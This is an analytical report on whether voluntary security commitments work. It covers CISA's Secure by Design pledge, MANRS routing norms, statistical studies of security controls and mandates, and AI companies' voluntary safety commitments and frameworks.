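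Far fewer companies have published evidence of progress. Jack Cable, a CISA adviser who helped lead the programme, told The Record that he counted about 15 concrete reports at the six-month mark, when every signer still had time left (*CISA's Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*). CISA's own list, *Secure by Design Progress Reports*, names ten companies, less than 3% of the 367 signers.

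Ten is a minimum, because the list leaves out some companies that did report progress. In *Secure by design from pledge to practice*, Casey Ellis of the security company Bugcrowd credited Tenable, Trend Micro and Google with doing so, and none of the three is on the list. Cable had said CISA would not remove inactive companies from the pledge. He expected the list to expose them by showing that they had published nothing. But the list is incomplete, so a customer cannot assume that a company missing from it has done nothing.

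### Changes before and after signing

Six months after the launch, The Record asked several large signers what they had done (*These major software firms took CISA’s secure-by-design pledge*). Answers from four of them show how much they already had in place.

| Company | Before signing | After signing |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | "Well aligned" with the goals, by its own account | Began requiring two-step login for administrator accounts in July 2024 |
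| Fortinet | No default passwords, a disclosure policy and labelled flaw records | Turned on automatic updates for entry-level devices and required two-step login for cloud services |
| Microsoft | Labelled flaw records and a plan to give customers more activity logs | Published records of critical cloud flaws and required two-step login for several cloud services |
| Sophos | Two-step login for all users | Planned new login methods, more activity logs and scheduled updates |

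Firms may have already planned some of the changes they made after signing. Amazon said that nearly 700,000 customers had started using two-step login since April 2024, the month before the pledge began. It did not say how many customers would normally have enrolled in that time.

Microsoft already had a strong reason to improve its security before the pledge. In 2023, Chinese hackers read American officials' email through its cloud service, and that November the company began a security programme called the Secure Future Initiative. Microsoft made its login requirement part of that programme and started enforcing it in October 2024, five months after the pledge launched. The pledge may still have affected the timing or details of the requirement.

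A breach is an even more likely explanation at Snowflake, which stores and analyses data for other companies. In the spring of 2024, criminals used stolen passwords to enter accounts that AT&T, Ticketmaster and other customers held with Snowflake without two-step login. Snowflake later announced that it would block password-only logins by November 2025, and CISA lists the announcement as progress on the pledge. But the new rule addressed the weakness that the criminals had used, so Snowflake would have had good reason to introduce it even without the pledge.

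Okta, which sells login systems, offers better evidence that the pledge itself changed something. David Bradbury, its chief security officer, said the company had found exceptions to some of its default settings "in the process of making this commitment". For example, 91% of its customers' administrators used two-step login, and Okta wanted to reach 100%. This is one executive's account, but a pledge could plausibly work this way, because a company has to compare its products with a list before signing.

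### CISA's account and the critics' reply

Cable said the pledge had "exceeded expectations" and was helping companies make small improvements faster. Easterly cited work at Google and Microsoft as evidence of "tangible improvements". CISA also held monthly meetings where specialists from the signers compared methods, usually in front of about 150 people.

Cable's claim about speed is reasonable, since a public deadline can help a security manager get money and staff. But to test it, researchers would need to know what schedule each company had for its changes before it signed, and signers did not have to publish that.

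Ellis, whose company had also signed, thought a lack of transparency and accountability among some signers had limited the pledge's impact in its first six months. Jon Clay of Trend Micro, another signer, pointed out that the signers were a very small fraction of the world's software developers.

Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) was more critical, saying that years of voluntary pledges had "underdelivered". It cited an August 2026 CISA review, which found that 41.5% of the entries in the agency's catalogue of exploited flaws belonged to types that had been common almost every year since 2019. This figure shows that the industry still has a serious problem, but it is weak evidence about the pledge because the catalogue includes products from companies that never signed and flaws that predate the pledge.

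Researchers could better test two of the goals by using public data to compare signers' flaw records with those of other software makers, before and after the signing dates. MITRE's *2025 Key Insights* (2025) shows that labelling improved overall. Among records assigned to the year's 25 most dangerous types of flaw, the share with labels that MITRE discourages fell from 10.2% to 5.4% in a year. That figure covers the whole industry, so it cannot show whether signers improved more than others.

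Disclosure policies have also been spreading quickly outside the pledge. *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities* (2026) checked the 40 companies in Germany's main share index, most of which do not sell business software. In 2023, half of them gave researchers a way to report flaws. By January 2025, 37 did, although some had only added a small contact file to their websites, less than the full policy CISA's signers promised. A signer that published a policy in 2024 may therefore have been following a wider trend.

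### After the programme's leaders left

Cable had described plans for an independent organisation to assess signers, a public CISA report on their progress and tougher requirements in the second year. But Cable left the agency in January 2025. The other two leaders, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, announced their departures on 21 April (MeriTalk, *Former CISA Officials to Continue Secure by Design Efforts at IST*), 17 days before the first signers' year ended.

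The new administration was also less inclined to pressure software companies. In March 2025, the industry group BSA asked the White House to end "quasi-regulatory actions in cybersecurity", though it did not name Secure by Design. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025) described the initiative as in limbo. CISA's acting director said only that its approach would "evolve".

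CISA did not formally end the programme. It still referred to Secure by Design as a current initiative in *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), and more companies signed. In July 2026 the agency and partners in Japan, Britain and the Netherlands published advice on vulnerability disclosure programmes, as Jamison (2026) reported in *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*. But the independent assessment and the public progress report do not appear to have followed, and the pledge still had seven goals in June 2026.

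Lord and Zabierek continued the work at a think tank and then founded a non-profit. In *Introducing the Software Safety Institute* (2026), they wrote that the software industry still rewards speed to market over customers' safety.

Buyers could supply some of the missing pressure. Bright Defense suggests that they use CISA's list of signers to decide which suppliers to ask for evidence. More than 200 companies and organisations have signed a newer open letter on defending against AI-enabled attacks. Rob Smith noted in *The Collective Cyber Defense letter wrote your next vendor questionnaire* (2026) that the letter has no deadlines or measurable targets. But it does propose measuring how many organisations are protected, how quickly companies contain attacks and whether fixes work, and Smith advised customers to ask for those figures when they renew a contract.

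### How false announcements divert internet traffic

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks. Each network announces to its neighbours which internet addresses it can reach, and the neighbours pass the announcement on. The system has no built-in way to check whether an announcement is true.

Suppose a bank's website uses addresses that belong to network A. If network B announces that the addresses are its own, any network that accepts the announcement may send the bank's customers to B instead. B could discard the traffic, making the website seem down, or show visitors a fake website. Some false announcements are mistakes, but others are deliberate. In 2018, for example, thieves diverted traffic meant for an Amazon service in order to steal cryptocurrency.

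Operators can prevent this kind of diversion in two steps. Network A registers its addresses in a public database, and other networks check announcements against the database and discard false ones. Registration helps only if other networks check, and they cannot check an address that nobody has registered. Operators have a weak incentive to pay for these measures, because a diversion usually harms an internet provider's customers more than the provider itself.

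MANRS members promise to take both steps. Internet providers agree to block false announcements from their customers, register their own addresses and keep their contact details up to date. At least 90% of the address blocks that an internet provider announces must match a registry, compared with 100% for cloud companies. Cloud companies must also block traffic with forged sender addresses, which is optional for internet providers.

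The Internet Society, the non-profit that hosted the scheme, launched a public website in 2019 with statistics on how well networks followed these practices. The Register's *Mind your MANRS* (2019) described it as naming and shaming careless operators. The Internet Society later declined to name the members that fell short, and instead sent each one a private monthly report. Researchers could still check members' practices themselves, because the registries and large collections of routing announcements are public.

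### How many members kept their promises

*Mind Your MANRS* (Du, Testart and colleagues, 2022) was the first independent study of whether members met the two main requirements. It compared the routes that networks announced in May 2022 with the public registries.

Of 849 networks run by member internet providers, 95% met the 90% registration requirement. The rate is still 95% without the 95 networks that passed automatically because they announced no addresses.

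Du and colleagues reported that 83% of members fully met the requirement to block false announcements, but that figure includes 359 networks, out of 794, that passed on no announcements from customers and so had nothing to block. Among the other 435, the rate was 69%.

| Size of member network | Passed on customers' announcements | Passed on none that conflicted with the registries |
|---|---|---|
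| Small (up to 2 customer networks) | 104 | 101 (97%) |
| Medium (3 to 180) | 307 | 200 (65%) |
| Large (more than 180) | 24 | 0 |
| Total | 435 | 301 (69%) |

None of the large networks, which have the most customers to check, passed. MANRS had not set a pass mark for internet providers, so the researchers applied a strict one and counted a single conflicting announcement as a failure. At the median large member, only 2.5% of customers' announcements conflicted with the registries.

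A conflict also does not necessarily mean that someone has diverted traffic. The researchers studied six organisations that had missed the registration target and found that more than half of the mismatches involved two networks with the same owner or a business relationship. Many of these were probably errors in the records.

A follow-up, *Studying Conformance of MANRS Members* (Du, 2023), reported that 85% of members met both requirements in November 2022. If Du again counted networks with nothing to block as meeting them, the share among the rest would be lower.

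### Members compared with other networks

Du and colleagues could apply the same tests to networks that had never joined. They looked most closely at a newer registry that uses digital signatures, because the older registries contain more errors.

| Measure in May 2022 | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Share of address space in the signed registry | 58% | 30% |
| Small networks whose announcements all matched it | 61% | 25% |
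| Medium networks whose announcements all matched it | 41% | 24% |
| Medium networks that passed on no announcements that conflicted with it | 91% | 92% |
| Large networks that passed on no announcements that conflicted with it | 46% | 36% |

Members did much better than non-members at registering their own addresses, but were not clearly better at blocking other networks' false announcements. Medium-sized members blocked them no better than non-members did, and the difference among large networks could easily be due to chance, since only 24 of them were members. However, valid announcements were more than twice as likely as false ones to favour routes through members' networks, which suggests that members as a group were blocking some of the false ones.

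Other studies also disagree about whether members do better than other networks. *Withdrawing the BGP Re-Routing Curtain* (2018) found signs that members filtered announcements more tightly. But Du and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Matthew Luckie and others that found no evidence that members were more likely to block traffic with forged sender addresses. Blocking such traffic is the measure that is optional for internet providers.

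Even the large gap in registration may be partly a selection effect, since members' use of the signed registry rose sharply after 2020, when Amazon, Cloudflare and others joined a new MANRS programme for cloud companies.

Researchers could test this with a difference-in-differences comparison, because they have each member's joining date and years of routing records. Du and colleagues did not run one, and left the question of whether MANRS had reduced the number of routing incidents to future work.

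### What public measurement made possible

The 2022 study led to some improvements. Du and colleagues contacted six organisations about their faulty announcements, and five replied. Two said they had found the cause and would fix it, and the researchers later confirmed from public data that both had fixed it. The other three used the findings to investigate.

The private monthly reports had been less effective. Three of the five organisations said they read the reports but needed more practical information, while respondents from the other two did not know about them. Two operators also said that complicated business relationships and outdated equipment made the requirements hard to meet.

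Public data also showed that membership can leave gaps, because an organisation can enrol only some of its networks in MANRS. Du and colleagues found 117 member organisations that announced some of their addresses from networks they had not enrolled. Eight announced all their addresses that way, so the scheme's rules covered none of those addresses. Their security was not necessarily poor, since most of the unenrolled networks in the organisations studied more closely still met the registration standard.

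Some members did not correct their failures even though the evidence was publicly available. Over three months in 2022, 35 internet providers' networks missed the registration target in all 12 weekly checks. Du and colleagues did not name the organisations in their case studies because doing so could harm those organisations' reputations, so customers could not use the paper to choose a provider. They did publish their code, so others can repeat the analysis.

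While operators of the system that translates website names into internet addresses were still drafting their own norms, *Observable KINDNS* (2022) examined which of the possible practices outsiders could measure.

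## Statistical studies of voluntary and required security measures

A few studies of other security measures come closer to establishing cause and effect than the research on MANRS. They help to show whether security controls work and whether it matters that an organisation adopted them voluntarily, though most do not examine a voluntary framework directly.

### Whether controls reduce attacks

A framework can reduce breaches only if the controls it recommends work. It is hard to tell whether they do, because organisations often buy security after an attack.

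*The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) paired 102 American organisations that had disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020 with 102 others of similar size in the same industries. In 2018, both groups had products serving an average of about 1.5 of the five functions in NIST's framework. By 2022, the average was 2.4 among the attacked organisations and 1.9 among the others. Someone who saw only the 2022 figures would find that the better-protected organisations had suffered more attacks, and might conclude that security products were useless or harmful.

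Researchers can get around this problem with an instrument, which is something that leads some firms to have more controls than others but is otherwise unrelated to their chance of an attack. A lottery for free security software would be ideal. Winners would have more controls than losers, and because they would be picked at random, any difference in later attacks would come from the software.

Gandal, Moore and colleagues did not have random assignment, so *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* uses guidance that Israel's National Cyber Directorate issued in June 2017. In 2020 and 2021, Israel's statistics bureau asked businesses whether they had followed the guidance, which of 20 security measures they used, and whether they had handled a cyberattack in the past 12 months. Firms had to reply, and 81% of the 2,500 in the sample did. The analysis covers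 the 993 that knew of the guidance. Although the survey called it a directive, 609 of them said they had not fully followed it.

Gandal and colleagues reasoned that firms that followed the guidance had probably installed their controls before the 12 months in question. Firms that had the same controls but had not followed the guidance, they thought, were more likely to have bought them after an attack. The raw figures fit this reasoning. They cover six basic measures: strong passwords, regular updates, two-step login, malware detection, software that the manufacturer still supports, and encryption.

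| Share of firms that handled an attack | Fully followed the guidance | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Used all six basic measures | 47% | 65% |
| Used fewer than six | 38% | 41% |

Without the instrument, and after controlling for size, industry and use of online services, firms with all six measures were about 10 percentage points more likely to have handled an attack. When Gandal and colleagues used the instrument, the result reversed, and they estimated that adopting all six measures would cut the yearly chance of handling an attack from 80% to 42% for a large firm that sold online and used cloud services.

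That 38-point reduction comes from a much smaller difference in the data. After the same adjustments, firms that followed the guidance were 15.4 points more likely to use all six measures. The published estimates imply that they were also about 5.8 points less likely to have handled an attack. The method divides one by the other:

effect of the six measures = −5.8 ÷ 15.4 ≈ −0.38, or 38 percentage points

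The division assumes that the whole 5.8-point difference came from the extra controls. If a third of it came from something else about these firms, the estimated effect would fall to about 25 points. The estimate is also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 81 points to an increase of about 5, so the study does not quite rule out that the extra controls had no effect (p = 0.09). Gandal and colleagues also report a one-sided test, which can detect only a reduction, and the result is statistically significant at the usual threshold on that test.

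These firms chose whether to follow the guidance, so those that did probably differed from the rest in other ways that mattered. Gandal and colleagues treat following the guidance as a sign of vigilance, and argue that vigilance affects attacks only through the controls a firm adopts. But a vigilant firm may also set up its controls more carefully or react faster to warnings, and the survey recorded only whether a firm had each control. The same selection effect makes the insurance figures for Cyber Essentials hard to interpret.

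Gandal and colleagues note that some firms may have followed the guidance because of an earlier attack. They calculate that this would make the true benefit larger than their estimate.

The survey also counted failed attacks, and only about 10% of the firms that had handled an attack reported any harm. Two-step login may stop an intruder without preventing the attempt, so the study could miss some of the controls' benefit. It is still better evidence that basic controls help than a simple comparison would be, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

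### Orders compared with advice

Since November 2021, CISA has published a list of software flaws that attackers are using, with a deadline for fixing each one. A directive required federal agencies to meet the deadlines, but other organisations could ignore them. Both groups receive the same information, so the list allows a fairly direct comparison of mandatory and voluntary deadlines.

*A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) made that comparison using scans of more than 1 million organisations by Bitsight, a company that sells security ratings. On average, federal agencies fixed 63% more of the flaws by the deadline than other organisations did, a difference of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies fixed only 53.6% in time, despite the binding order, while other organisations fixed 34.2%.

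Edwards gives repair times in days for organisations as a whole, but not for federal agencies separately. Organisations took a median of 174 days to fix a listed flaw and 621 days to fix an unlisted one. Much of that gap arises because listed flaws tended to be more severe. Nearly 60% of them were critical, compared with 30% of the others. Organisations fixed listed critical flaws 2.6 times as fast as unlisted critical ones, but listing made almost no difference for flaws of medium severity. A flaw that criminals are using also attracts news coverage and warnings from the manufacturer, so some organisations would have hurried to fix it without CISA's list.

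The gap between agencies and other organisations is better evidence, but agencies may have been faster before the directive. Large organisations generally fix flaws sooner than small ones, and Edwards does not report adjusting the comparison for size. CISA had also given agencies an earlier order about flaws on internet-facing systems. Researchers could test for such differences by checking whether agencies were just as far ahead on flaws that CISA had not listed, or on similar flaws before November 2021.

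State and local governments provide a rough check on whether federal agencies did better simply because they were public bodies. They also depend on public budgets, but the directive does not bind them. Governments of all levels, as a group, were among the slower to fix listed flaws, even though the group included the faster federal agencies. This makes public status a less likely explanation. The directive probably did speed up repairs, though perhaps by less than 15 points.

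Bitsight's scans could detect only about 20% of the flaws on the list, mostly on internet-facing machines, so agencies could be doing better or worse on their internal systems. Bitsight also has a commercial interest in showing that many organisations are slow to fix flaws, because it sells ratings that identify such organisations, but this gives it no obvious reason to favour federal agencies.

Advice alone still leaves many known flaws open. According to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026*, Verizon found that organisations fix only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list. The number of listed flaws they had to fix also rose by nearly 50% in 2025. Organisations respond faster when they see a serious threat. In Edwards's data, they fixed flaws used in ransomware attacks 2.5 times as fast as other listed flaws.

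CISA replaced the directive in June 2026. Under the new one, the urgency of a fix depends partly on whether the affected system faces the internet and how much control an attacker would gain, according to ExecutiveGov. The agency "strongly encourages" other organisations to do the same, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that approves cloud services for government use, made matching rules compulsory from 7 December 2026 for cloud companies that want government customers, though they remain optional for competitors that don't.

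### Voluntary and required investment in hospitals

The strongest statistical case for voluntary action comes from American hospitals. *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) separated security investments made before any breach from those made afterwards, then compared how soon hospitals suffered a security failure, controlling for size and other traits. The study covered 2,386 hospitals over five years, according to *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* (Johnson, 2013).

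Hospitals that invested early in security had fewer failures, and Kwon and Johnson calculated that early investment was also more cost-effective. But early investment had less effect where the law put pressure on hospitals to improve security, and Kwon and Johnson concluded that voluntary investments had more impact than those made under outside pressure.

The main analysis counted security controls, and an appendix repeats it using estimated spending. The figures below come from the appendix.

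| Factor | Estimated effect on the rate of security failures |
|---|---|
| One more unit of early investment, without legal pressure | 4.0% lower |
| One more unit of early investment, with legal pressure | 0.9% lower |
| One more unit of investment after a breach, without legal pressure | No detectable effect |
| Legal pressure, for a hospital with no security investment | 79% lower |

In a broad sample of hospitals, legal pressure therefore removed more than three-quarters of the estimated benefit of each unit of early investment. The estimate is slightly less than two standard errors from zero, so its exact size is uncertain.

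Kwon and Johnson's explanation, according to Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*, is that a hospital under a mandate may try to satisfy the rule instead of studying its own risks. For example, it might buy encryption because a regulator expects it, even though its most urgent problem is that former employees can still log in. A hospital that invests voluntarily can start with the former employees' accounts.

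Selection could produce the same pattern. Suppose 40 of 100 hospitals are careful and 60 are careless, and each would have a 10% chance of a breach without a security tool. The tool cuts that chance to 5% at a careful hospital, which uses it well, and to 8% at a careless one.

| | Only careful hospitals buy the tool | The law makes every hospital buy it |
|---|---|---|
| Average reduction per buyer | 5 percentage points | 3.2 percentage points |
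| Expected breaches among all 100 hospitals | 8.0 | 6.8 |

The tool seems less effective under the law because careless hospitals now have it too. It works as well as before at each hospital, and total breaches fall. A government that looked only at the first row might repeal a useful law.

Because hospitals chose when to invest, Kwon and Johnson added a statistical correction for self-selection. In one model the correction was large and statistically significant, which suggests that hospitals' choices reflected differences not captured in the other data. It was not significant in the model behind the table of estimates, which separates early from later investment. This makes selection less likely to explain the whole result. But the correction depends on assumptions about why hospitals invest, and it does not show whether the law prompted investment by hospitals that would use their tools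 less well.

In the last row of the table of estimates, legal pressure itself is associated with far fewer failures. Taken literally, the model predicts that a hospital would have fewer failures with legal pressure than without it unless its early investment exceeded about 48 units (1.550 ÷ 0.032, the law's direct effect divided by the benefit it removes per unit of early investment). The table does not define a unit, so readers cannot tell from it how many hospitals invested that much. Hospitals under legal pressure may also have differed from others in ways the model did not account for.

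An earlier study also suggests that rules affect hospitals with strong and weak security differently. *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013) used data from 243 hospitals and found that compliance had no effect on actual security at those with well-developed security operations. Kroll (2014), the company whose survey data the study used, reported that compliance did improve protection at the hospitals with the worst security. The study measured compliance by hospitals' own perception, so this is not strong evidence, but it fits the idea that rules help most at organisations that would not have acted on their own.

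Voluntary investment probably achieves more per dollar, partly because hospitals choose what to fix and partly because careful hospitals are the ones that volunteer. But a voluntary policy would not necessarily produce fewer breaches overall, because hospitals that never volunteer would stay unprotected.

### Why more security tools can accompany more breaches

Angst and colleagues, whose study of symbolic adoption also covered hospitals, counted up to ten security technologies at each hospital, including firewalls and encryption. They matched the counts with 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013. Hospitals with more of these technologies were more likely to have a breach, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

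The two studies may disagree partly because they counted breaches differently. When one hospital in a chain suffered a breach, Angst and colleagues recorded a breach at every hospital in the chain, reasoning that most chains kept a shared index of patients. They counted 515 hospitals with a breach from 2005 to 2010, compared with 234 in Kwon and Johnson's 2014 study. If large chains also bought more security technology, this method could make the technology appear to be associated with breaches.

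Timing may also explain the result, because Angst and colleagues averaged each hospital's tools over all the available years, so a firewall bought after a breach counted the same as one the hospital had owned all along. However, when they tested whether tools in one year predicted breaches in later years, and whether breaches predicted later purchases, their results barely changed. They suggested that well-publicised security systems might attract hackers. Hospitals with better tools may also detect more of their breaches.

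Angst and colleagues argued that security tools helped only hospitals that had made security part of their daily work. Even in those hospitals, more tools did not make breaches significantly less likely. Their likelihood of a breach levelled off after 2006, while it kept rising at hospitals that had adopted the tools only symbolically.

The model estimated that by 2013 the chance of a breach was about 38 percentage points higher in the symbolic group, although only 2.1% of all hospitals had a breach that year. Both figures can be right only if the symbolic group made up at most about 6% of hospitals. Because the model used breach data to form the group, the group may be little more than the hospitals with the worst breach records. Its members tended to be smaller, older and for-profit, but those traits could make breaches more likely for other reasons, such as tight budgets.

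*Where is IT in Information Security?*, a study of 260 US-listed companies over eight years, also concludes that security measures alone may not prevent breaches and that companies must combine them with awareness of threats. Gandal and colleagues note that the study estimated awareness by counting security terms in company filings. A company can add such terms without changing how its staff behave, so the study is weak evidence that awareness makes security measures effective.

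### Attestation in return for payments

A later hospital study examined a scheme partway between a voluntary framework and a law. The American government offered to pay hospitals for adopting electronic health records if they attested that they met the "meaningful use" standards, which also covered protecting patients' data. Hospitals could decline and forgo the money.

In *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, Kwon and Johnson (2018) matched hospitals that had attested to the first stage of the standards with similar hospitals that had not, and compared their breaches using a difference-in-differences analysis.

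| Type of breach | First effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| By outsiders | Fewer breaches | No further improvement the following year |
| Accidental, by staff | More breaches | Fewer breaches |
| Deliberate, by staff | No link found | No link found |

Accidental breaches may have risen at first because staff were still learning to use new record systems, a problem that Angst and colleagues also suspected in their own data. If so, attestation did not cause the increase. The study is hard to interpret mainly because hospitals were changing their record systems and their security at about the same time. The early fall in outside breaches could have come from newer software, the security standards, or both.

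Hospitals also chose when to attest, so some may have attested just before their security would have improved anyway. The results still suggest that a payment tied to a declaration can bring some real improvement. They also show that a one-year study could have led to the wrong conclusion about accidental breaches.

### Internal-control frameworks and ISO 27001 certificates

A framework can affect security even if that is not its main purpose. The COSO framework, published by a committee of American accounting and finance organisations of the same name, helps companies check that their internal controls work, particularly those behind their financial reports. The 2013 edition, which replaced one from 1992, could lead companies to extend their controls over computer systems.

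In *COSO Framework Adoption and Cybersecurity Breaches*, Tadesse, Walton and Zhang found that companies that adopted the new edition of the framework had a lower risk of a breach for up to three years. They also found evidence that the new edition helped companies identify serious weaknesses in their computer controls before a breach occurred. Fixing those weaknesses could plausibly explain the lower risk, but so could better auditors and managers, if companies that had them adopted the new edition sooner. The study found an association and does not establish that the framework itself prevented breaches.

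There is less evidence on the effects of ISO/IEC 27001 certificates, even though an outside auditor checks them. Gandal and colleagues cite only two studies. In one, Toftegaard found mixed results for the technical security of Norwegian electricity grid operators. In the other, Malliouris and Simpson found that shares performed worse than expected when companies became compliant with the standard.

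The share-price result is weak evidence about security. Investors may have thought the certificate cost more than it was worth, or suspected that a company needed it because of a problem. The Norwegian study is more relevant because it examined the operators' systems, but it covered only one industry in one country, which is too narrow to support a general conclusion.

### Compulsory disclosure

Governments can also require companies to describe their security measures without prescribing any. The US Securities and Exchange Commission issued guidance on disclosing cyber risks in 2011 and 2018, then made disclosure compulsory in 2023. Listed companies must now explain in a separate section of their annual reports how they manage cyber risks and how the board oversees that work.

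In *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure*, Haapamäki and Sihvonen analysed this section in 3,440 annual reports from 2024. Most companies complied, and they wrote new material instead of moving text from elsewhere in the report. The new sections varied widely in length, repetition and detail. Larger companies and those with higher-quality auditors tended to differ from the rest, but a past cyber incident made no difference to how a company described its security.

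When a company describes its security vaguely, readers cannot easily tell whether it had few security measures to report or left out details that could help an attacker. Industry groups had raised this concern about attackers before the rule took effect.

Haapamäki and Sihvonen found that investors barely responded to the new information, as measured by share prices, analysts' questions on earnings calls and downloads of the reports. Companies may already have disclosed the important facts elsewhere, or investors may have found the sections uninformative. In either case, the first year gave companies little reason to expect investors to reward better descriptions of their security.

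The rule may have had more effect inside companies. Aalto University's *Companies disclose more on cybersecurity* reports that experts interviewed for the study thought the rule had made companies document who was responsible for security and how they made decisions. That could lead to improvements, for example if a board discovers that nobody is in charge of backups. But the study measured what companies wrote, not which controls they used or how many breaches they had. And because the rule began to apply to listed companies at almost the same time, there are few similar companies for comparison.

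## What AI companies did after making voluntary safety commitments

AI companies have also made public promises about safety and security, which outsiders have found about as hard to check as CISA's Secure by Design pledge. Seven companies agreed to commitments with the White House in July 2023, and 16 signed another set at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, but neither set carried penalties. Since then, several companies have loosened their safety policies, while California, New York and the European Union have turned parts of the promises into law.

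### What the companies promised

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments, four of which concern testing and security.

| Topic | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have staff and outsiders probe new models for dangers, including how far a model can help someone find and exploit software flaws |
| Model weights | Limit access to staff who need it, store the weights securely and watch for insider threats |
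| Outside reports | Offer bounties or prizes to people who report weaknesses |
| Public reports | Publish the results of safety tests for each major new model |

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns during training. A thief who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards.

Eight more companies joined in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024, bringing the total to 16. The original promises about particular models applied only to those more powerful than any already released, so a company behind the leaders could launch a new model that they didn't cover. The September version instead covered new models more powerful than the company's own best. Neither version assigned anyone to monitor the companies.

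The Seoul commitments were more specific about what a company should do when a model becomes dangerous. In AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), signers agreed to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable and to assess their models against it before release. If they could not keep the risk below that level, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The commitments also repeated most of the White House promises, including those on red-teaming and model weights.

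Unlike the White House commitments, the Seoul text had a deadline. Before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, each signer had to publish a safety framework explaining how it would manage severe risks. Signers could later change their approach but had to publish their reasons.

### How companies scored on the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

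The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 (83%), and Apple lowest, with four (13%).

| Commitment or indicator | Result |
|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated images and sound | 92% on average |
| Rewarding outside reports of weaknesses | 34% on average, with eight companies at zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% on average, with 11 companies at zero |
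| Red-teaming for every type of risk listed | Two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Sharing non-public information with the government | The same two, because they had agreed to let a government institute test their models |

The 92% average is inflated because eight of the 16 companies made no models that produce images or sound, and most of those eight passed automatically. The other eight companies averaged 84%. The figures for network operators that had no customers' announcements to block are inflated in the same way.

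The score for model weights rests on three indicators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two, Amazon and Google met one, and the other 11 companies met none:

(3 × 2 + 2 × 1) ÷ (16 × 3) = 8 ÷ 48 ≈ 17%

The paper's summary gives an average of 17%, but its main text gives 22.9%. The higher figure cannot be right, because the average would have been only 20.8% even if all five companies had met two indicators.

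A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, because Wang and colleagues scored only what companies disclosed, and only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything. Companies may keep quiet about their defences to avoid helping attackers. Some of the signers develop few models of their own, so the commitment had little to do with their business. But every indicator for model weights was met by at least one company, which suggests that the others could have revealed more without much risk.

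Some of the high scores are generous too, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step when a commitment was vague, even if the company did other things that worked against it. Meta, for instance, received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

The study also cannot show what the companies would have done without the commitments. The seven original signers averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that joined in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would be a selection effect. OpenAI (2025) cited its security spending in an account of how it had met its voluntary commitments, but wrote that this spending began "years before ChatGPT or the API launched",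 and ChatGPT came out eight months before the White House agreement.

Wang and colleagues recommend that signers publish a report after six months listing what they did for each commitment, partly to show what they changed. The White House did not ask signers for such a report.

### Who published a safety framework

Compliance with the Seoul deadline was easier to judge, because a company either publishes a framework or does not. A civil society group tracked the 16 original signers and found that six had fully met the commitments by the deadline, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

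More companies published frameworks later. Four more had signed the commitments since the summit. The non-profit METR, which evaluates AI models, counted 12 published frameworks in December 2025 in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR's list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signers that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts these two as failures, for a total of eight among the 20 signers.

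Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had still not published a framework by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce the dangers of AI, and seven outside experts grade the companies for its index.

The deadline probably prompted some companies to write a framework. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit, so the summit did not prompt that one. But companies announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Many of these companies had no earlier framework, and the deadline could plausibly explain why so many appeared in the same year. This is evidence that the commitments changed what companies published, but weaker evidence that they changed how companies built or tested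 their models.

### What the frameworks require

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

Those industries have had decades to develop their methods, so the low scores are unsurprising. But a company that copied the best provision from each of its rivals would have scored 51%, nearly three times the median. The difference was widest in governance, which includes audits and risk committees. Companies could borrow these from banks or airlines without solving new technical problems.

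The frameworks were also vague about when a company would act. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and described intolerable risks with words like "severe" that nobody can measure. This vagueness makes them hard to audit, like NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. None of the 12 companies promised to let outside testers publish their findings without interference.

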